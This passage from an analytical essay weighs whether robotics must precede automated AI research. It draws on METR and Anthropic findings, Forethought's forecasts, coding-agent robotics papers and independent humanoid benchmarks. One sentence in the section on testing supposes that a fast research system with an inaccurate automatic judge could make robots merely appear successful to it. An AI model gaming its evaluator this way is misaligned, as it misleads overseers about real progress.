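| Judgement | Experts rejected the results after agents had done all the engineering | Perhaps, if the grounding reading is right |
| Reliability | People had to intervene in more than half of OpenAI's successful longer tasks | Probably not, since most of the tasks and errors are digital |
| Compute | Agents have to wait for experiments on scarce chips | No |
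| Perception | None of these researchers or companies gives one | It might help with diagrams and screenshots |
| Physical access | None of these researchers or companies gives one | Only where an agent has to repair or build something |

Nobody in this group cites the lack of a body as a reason research agents fail. This is some evidence against the task reading, because people who use these agents every day would probably notice if experiments kept stopping for lack of physical help. The evidence is limited because these people mostly give agents work that can be done on a computer and leave repairs to technicians. But a company can keep dividing the work that way, and few tasks in AI research are physical.

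The grounding explanation is harder to rule out. If a system that has never handled objects can learn to code but not to choose good questions, its users would see this pattern and blame poor judgement, without necessarily suspecting that the cause was a lack of physical experience.

AI systems might overcome their weakness in research judgement through more practice at research, without training on video or robot data. If Anthropic's ratings are roughly right, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. The view that judgement requires grounding in the physical world would gain support if that share stopped rising while Claude's engineering kept improving, and more support if a model trained on video or robot data then did better. A plateau alone wouldn't be enough, because judgement could be hard to learn for other reasons, such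 as the months it can take to find out whether a question was worth asking.

### Which loop the evidence is about

Almost all of this evidence is about people using AI to build better AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Anthropic's definition of RSI requires a system to design and develop its successor autonomously, and by that definition RSI hasn't begun. But AI is already helping people build better AI faster, and they didn't have to solve robotics first.

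Doubling the pace of research once doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If Claude made research twice as fast and then never improved, Anthropic would get new models sooner, but research would stay only twice as fast, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. For the loop to sustain itself, each better model has to speed up research enough to outweigh that difficulty, with the same number of people and chips.

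Anthropic's data come from a period when training compute was still growing. METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration, but some of the progress that AI now speeds up may still depend on each generation of models getting more chips than the last. In that case, the feedback loop would weaken if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Naam estimated in September, before METR published its findings, that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If those findings meant that the loop was already twice as strong as he had assumed, it would still need to become 2.5 to 5 times stronger. Mowshowitz, by contrast, sees no clear bottlenecks and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear.

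METR's public findings cover only one year at one company, which is too little to settle which of them is right. A better test would track how quickly Anthropic's algorithms improve from one model to the next with chips and staff held fixed. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

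## Whether automated research would solve robotics and video

Anthropic thinks robotics might follow quickly once AI can improve itself, whereas the original claim puts robotics first. Automated researchers could work on robots as well as on language models. But many robotics experiments, unlike those on language models, take place in the physical world rather than on a computer, so a large speed-up in AI research might produce a much smaller one in robotics.

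### Why physical work would probably come later

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, gives three reasons to expect AI to take over physical tasks after cognitive ones. The cognitive tasks in a field such as AI research are less varied. Documents and screen recordings already show how people do them, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. Digital tasks also avoid many real-world complications.

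Forethought also expects physical progress to be slower once it starts. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year, and robot technology every one to four years. A company with a better AI can run millions of copies immediately, but it would need years to build millions of robots.

Until then, AI could direct human workers, as Cotra and Lee also expect. Forethought guesses that better workers, better-run firms and former office workers taking manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. If that is even roughly right, AI companies could get many more chips and power stations without waiting for robots.

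Forethought thinks that once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One of its arguments is that American factories produced about half as much value in 2022 as their equipment and buildings were worth. If they made only more factories, they would double in about two years, and AI management could shorten that. Because the estimate assumes this level of control, it doesn't help to predict when robotics will be solved.

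### What researchers could do without a robot

Better learning algorithms would help most directly, because they could reduce the amount of robot data needed. If a thousand times more data were needed and the amount available doubled every year, collecting enough would take ten years. If automated researchers also halved the requirement every year, it would take five. Inference Magazine warns against assuming that algorithms for robots would improve as fast as those for language models, because researchers have to test changes on real machines.

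A good simulator would reduce the number of real tests, and AI can now help to build one. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment by the roboticist Ken Goldberg's group. The group gave a leading AI model a physics engine (software that calculates how objects move and collide) and a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar. The model built a simulation, and AI agents used it to improve the robot's program. In one trial, the real robot then pushed the bar over because the video hadn't shown how heavy it was. A more intelligent model might have guessed the weight better, but the robot could have found it out by pushing the bar gently.

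Automated researchers could also improve the world models that generate training data. Inference Magazine expects world models to help more with planning and rough movements than with fine control, which is consistent with the errors that appear in generated video when objects touch.

Video suits automated research better than robotics, because the experiments need only footage and chips. A program can hide the end of a clip, have a model predict what happens, and compare the prediction with the real ending. But learning from video may require a new paradigm, which is the kind of idea Lambert worries automated research might miss.

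Learning a skill by watching also remains difficult. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robot arms. Astra succeeded in 22.9% of trials with no example, 17.9% after seeing images of one successful attempt along with the arms' positions, and 12.9% after reading a description of that attempt. The objects in the example were in different places than in the trials, so Astra may have copied positions that no longer applied.

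### Coding agents as robot engineers

The clearest evidence that AI can speed up robotics comes from agents that write robots' software. In *GaP*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents a library of 51 ready-made skills, such as finding an object in a camera image, choosing a grip and planning a path. The agents connect these skills into a program, test it in simulation and change the parts that fail. The finished program runs without the agents.

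One task was to make popcorn on a stove. The first program turned the knob but often failed to pick up the pan, and succeeded in 33% of simulated trials. The agents changed how the program chose a grip, had the vision software look for the pan's handle, and adjusted where the robot put the pan down. Success rose to 94% in simulation, and the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts on a real stove.

These programs also handled change better than vision-language-action models did. In a simulated grocery task, two such models succeeded at least 96% of the time in the original layout, but only 20% when the items and basket were moved. The agents' program succeeded 97% of the time. However, the agents had the advantage of knowing the workspace and the shapes of the objects in advance, which is realistic for a factory but not for an unfamiliar kitchen.

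In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents did more of the research. Each agent controlled a two-armed robot, read papers, changed the training code, ran experiments and studied the failures. The tasks included putting pins into holes and cutting a zip tie. People first helped the agents build systems to reset each task and judge whether the robot had succeeded.

The robots reached 99% success, but the team allowed up to eight retries. If the robot had eight independent attempts, it would need only a 44% chance of success on each to get the same score. The team counts retries deliberately, because a useful robot has to recover from its mistakes.

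A much smaller model can do some of this work. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model running on one workstation controlled a robot that handled cups, pegs and a ring tower. A cup task took 4 to 14 minutes, largely because the model spent so long reasoning.

| Source | Task on a real robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Putting a requested grocery item in a basket | 25 of 25 |
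| Chen and colleagues | Packing groceries | 28 of 30 |
| Chen and colleagues | Making popcorn | 18 of 20 |
| Chen and colleagues | Plugging in USB-C cables | 121 of 130 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Pushing a block into place, inserting pins, cutting a zip tie | 99%, with up to eight retries |
| *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* | Cups, pegs and a ring tower | 30 of 45 |

These robots aren't ready to replace industrial ones. Chen and colleagues' robot took 67 seconds on average to pick something up and put it down, whereas industry expects about 7.

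Plugging in cables is close to the physical work that AI research involves, and Xiao and colleagues' agents also worked on seating graphics chips in a motherboard. Robots might therefore be able to do some data-centre repairs long before they can run a household.

The agents still depend on what people have built. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they did worse as researchers took away ready-made functions. But agents can build their own collection of functions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes ASPIRE, a system that inspects failed attempts, repairs its code and saves what works. Together, these features raised its success on a set of simulated tasks from 14% to 62%.

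In *RoboARC*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 90 simulated puzzles, such as separating interlocked parts and threading a rope, to find out what holds coding agents back. GPT-6 Astra solved 86% when it had the full state of the simulation and could start again after a mistake, but 43% when it had only the robot's sensors and one attempt.

The researchers then tested Astra on 15 puzzles it had solved only with the extra help. Giving Astra the objects' positions raised its success rate by 4 percentage points, giving it their shapes raised the rate by 13, and giving it both raised the rate by 36, from 24% to 60%. So on many of these puzzles, Astra could work out the right movements but couldn't see the objects' positions and shapes precisely enough.

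### When testing takes longer than thinking

Ambi Robotics, which makes warehouse robots, is a good example of how much time automation saves. According to Lorica, the company's agents studied 500 events from its robots' work and developed three possible improvements to the robots in about ten hours. Ambi then tested the changes in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two made the robots slower. The third raised output by 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30% of its American robots.

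Developing the changes took about 4% of the total time, so an AI that did it instantly would have finished only about 4% sooner. Ambi couldn't sensibly have skipped the tests, since most of the changes turned out not to help. Simulation doesn't remove the need for real-world tests either. All three agents that Xiao and colleagues compared learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

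More robots can shorten the wait. Xiao and colleagues cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two by using eight robots and eight agents instead of one of each. The speedup was much less than eightfold, partly because the agents spent more of their time reading about each other's work while the robots stood idle.

Automated research also needs a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the best of 13 automatic judges of robot tasks had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where random guessing would score 0.5. A fast research system with a judge that poor could spend much of its time making robots appear successful to the judge without making them better at the task. Purpose-built judges like those in Xiao and colleagues' work can be much more accurate, but someone has to set them up for each task.

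### Hands, touch and remote control

Even perfect software can only do what the robot's body allows. Inference Magazine compares an average man, who can lift about 20 kg in each hand, with two advanced robot hands that can carry 9 kg and 4 kg. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand in the comparison has 17 touch sensors and another has 94.

In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that companies training robots on video of people's hands are missing data about touch. If he is right, they need to develop better sensors before they can collect the data that matters most, and more video won't replace that data.

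AI could help with the hardware too. Inference Magazine describes work on artificial muscles and electronic skin, where AI might find new materials or decide where to put the sensors. But researchers still have to make the material and test whether it survives a month of heavy use. How much time AI saves depends on how many of these tests a simulation can replace. After that, factories have to make the parts cheaply and in large numbers.

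Robot hands are already improving. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the NEO home robot's hands have touch sensing, force control and water resistance. The robot still lacks reliable autonomy.

A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's article suggests a shortcut missing from its argument. People can learn to control an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, so an AI capable enough to cause an intelligence explosion should be able to do the same, without first inventing a new way to train robots. This is a strong point about tasks that people can already do with today's robots, but it doesn't help with tasks that need better robot hands.

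The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is an early test of this idea, because Astra chose every movement itself instead of handing control to a specialised robot model. Across 42 simulated tasks, it succeeded 22.48% of the time, more than any of 40 specialised models. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.88% with the same controls. Better general reasoning may not explain all of the improvement, since Vedder says Astra's training included robot data.

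Astra did well at tasks that required understanding an instruction, but succeeded at only 4% of those that required precision. The researchers stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment.

### Robots that learn on the job

Sergey Levine, a roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects robots to improve mainly by working. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he told Patel that his median estimate for a robot able to run a household was five years, or 2030. Such a robot could cook, shop and do the laundry for six months or a year with occasional instructions.

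Levine cares more about when robots become useful enough to leave the laboratory. A robot that makes coffee competently can learn from doing it and gradually take on the café's other tasks. He compares this with coding assistants, which began by completing single functions and now write much larger pieces of software.

Many household tasks are good for robot learning because mistakes are obvious and easy to fix. A robot that folds a shirt badly can unfold it and try again, whereas a self-driving car may not get a second chance. People can also help by talking to the robot. Physical Intelligence found that once its model was fairly competent, it could learn from instructions such as "put the cup in the sink".

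Patel objected that millions of people already use language models without the models obviously learning every job. Levine replied that developers do use this experience to improve the models, though people are still involved. Levine has a commercial interest in robots arriving soon, and his forecast depends on solving open research problems. But he thinks solving them requires a good combination of existing ideas more than profoundly new ones, so his forecast doesn't require AI research to be automated first.

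If Levine is right, robotics and the automation of AI research can advance at the same time. Robots could improve by doing paid work while coding agents improve by running experiments on computers. Each could also help the other, because better learning algorithms let robots learn more from their experience, and robots could eventually help build data centres.

### General-purpose robots in late 2026

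The most informative independent results come from *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026). Between 17 September and 28 October, paid operators tested eight AI models at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Five of the models were vision-language-action models, and the other three were general models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). The operators made up tasks using whatever objects were at the site, and compared two models at a time without knowing which they were.

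No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six kinds of task, from picking things up to using tools. The overall success rate was 31% on tasks that operators rated between 1 and 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Astra and Claude got slightly further through their tasks on average than the specialised models they were compared with, while Grok did worse.

The vision-language-action models did much better when they could train on 100 demonstrations of a task. On each of three types of robot arm, the best model then averaged between 82% and 94%. On a humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks.

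People had recorded those demonstrations by controlling the same robots remotely, so the humanoid's body could do the tasks and the problem, at least for these five, was the AI controlling it. This supports the expectation that automated research would help, as well as Cotra's suspicion that control is the main weakness of today's humanoids. But five tasks that people chose because the robot could do them can't show that its hands are good enough for the full range of household tasks.

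Companies report better results for their own robots. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes tests in which Helix 2.5, the latest version of Figure's model, had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. It completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a similar model that hadn't first trained on recordings of people. The robot had practised the tasks elsewhere, so these results aren't comparable with the 13% in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

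According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved. 1X says its NEO robot will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can book a remote expert for harder tasks.

Robots are therefore still far from running an unfamiliar household for weeks without help. A robot doing 20 tasks a day would have to complete about 99.8% of them, after any retries, to have an even chance of going three weeks without human help.

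### What would show which comes first

The claim that robotics must come first would be wrong if AI trained a better successor without human help, and kept doing so faster and faster on the same chips, while robots still failed most of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks. It would be harder to interpret the opposite result, in which robots ran households but people still chose AI companies' experiments, because research judgement might be hard to learn for other reasons.

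To learn why robots improved, researchers could also repeat the same independent tests every few months and record how much robot data each model was trained on. If success rates rose quickly with the same data and the same robots, and AI had designed the new training methods, automated research would be the likely cause. If success rates rose mainly as robots spent more hours at work, that would support Levine's expectation.

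In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a more controlled comparison. They distinguish a robot that gets better at a task from a system that gets better at teaching robots. For example, a robot might learn from failed grasps to drop fewer cups. A system might detect that its training data contains too few examples of slips and change how it collects data from then on.

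To test whether an AI's revision of a robot learning method helps, researchers would start two robots with the same skills and resources. They would train one with the old method and the other with the revised method, then use independent tests to measure which improved more. If the revised method consistently produced more improvement across different tasks and robots, automated research would be helping to solve robotics.
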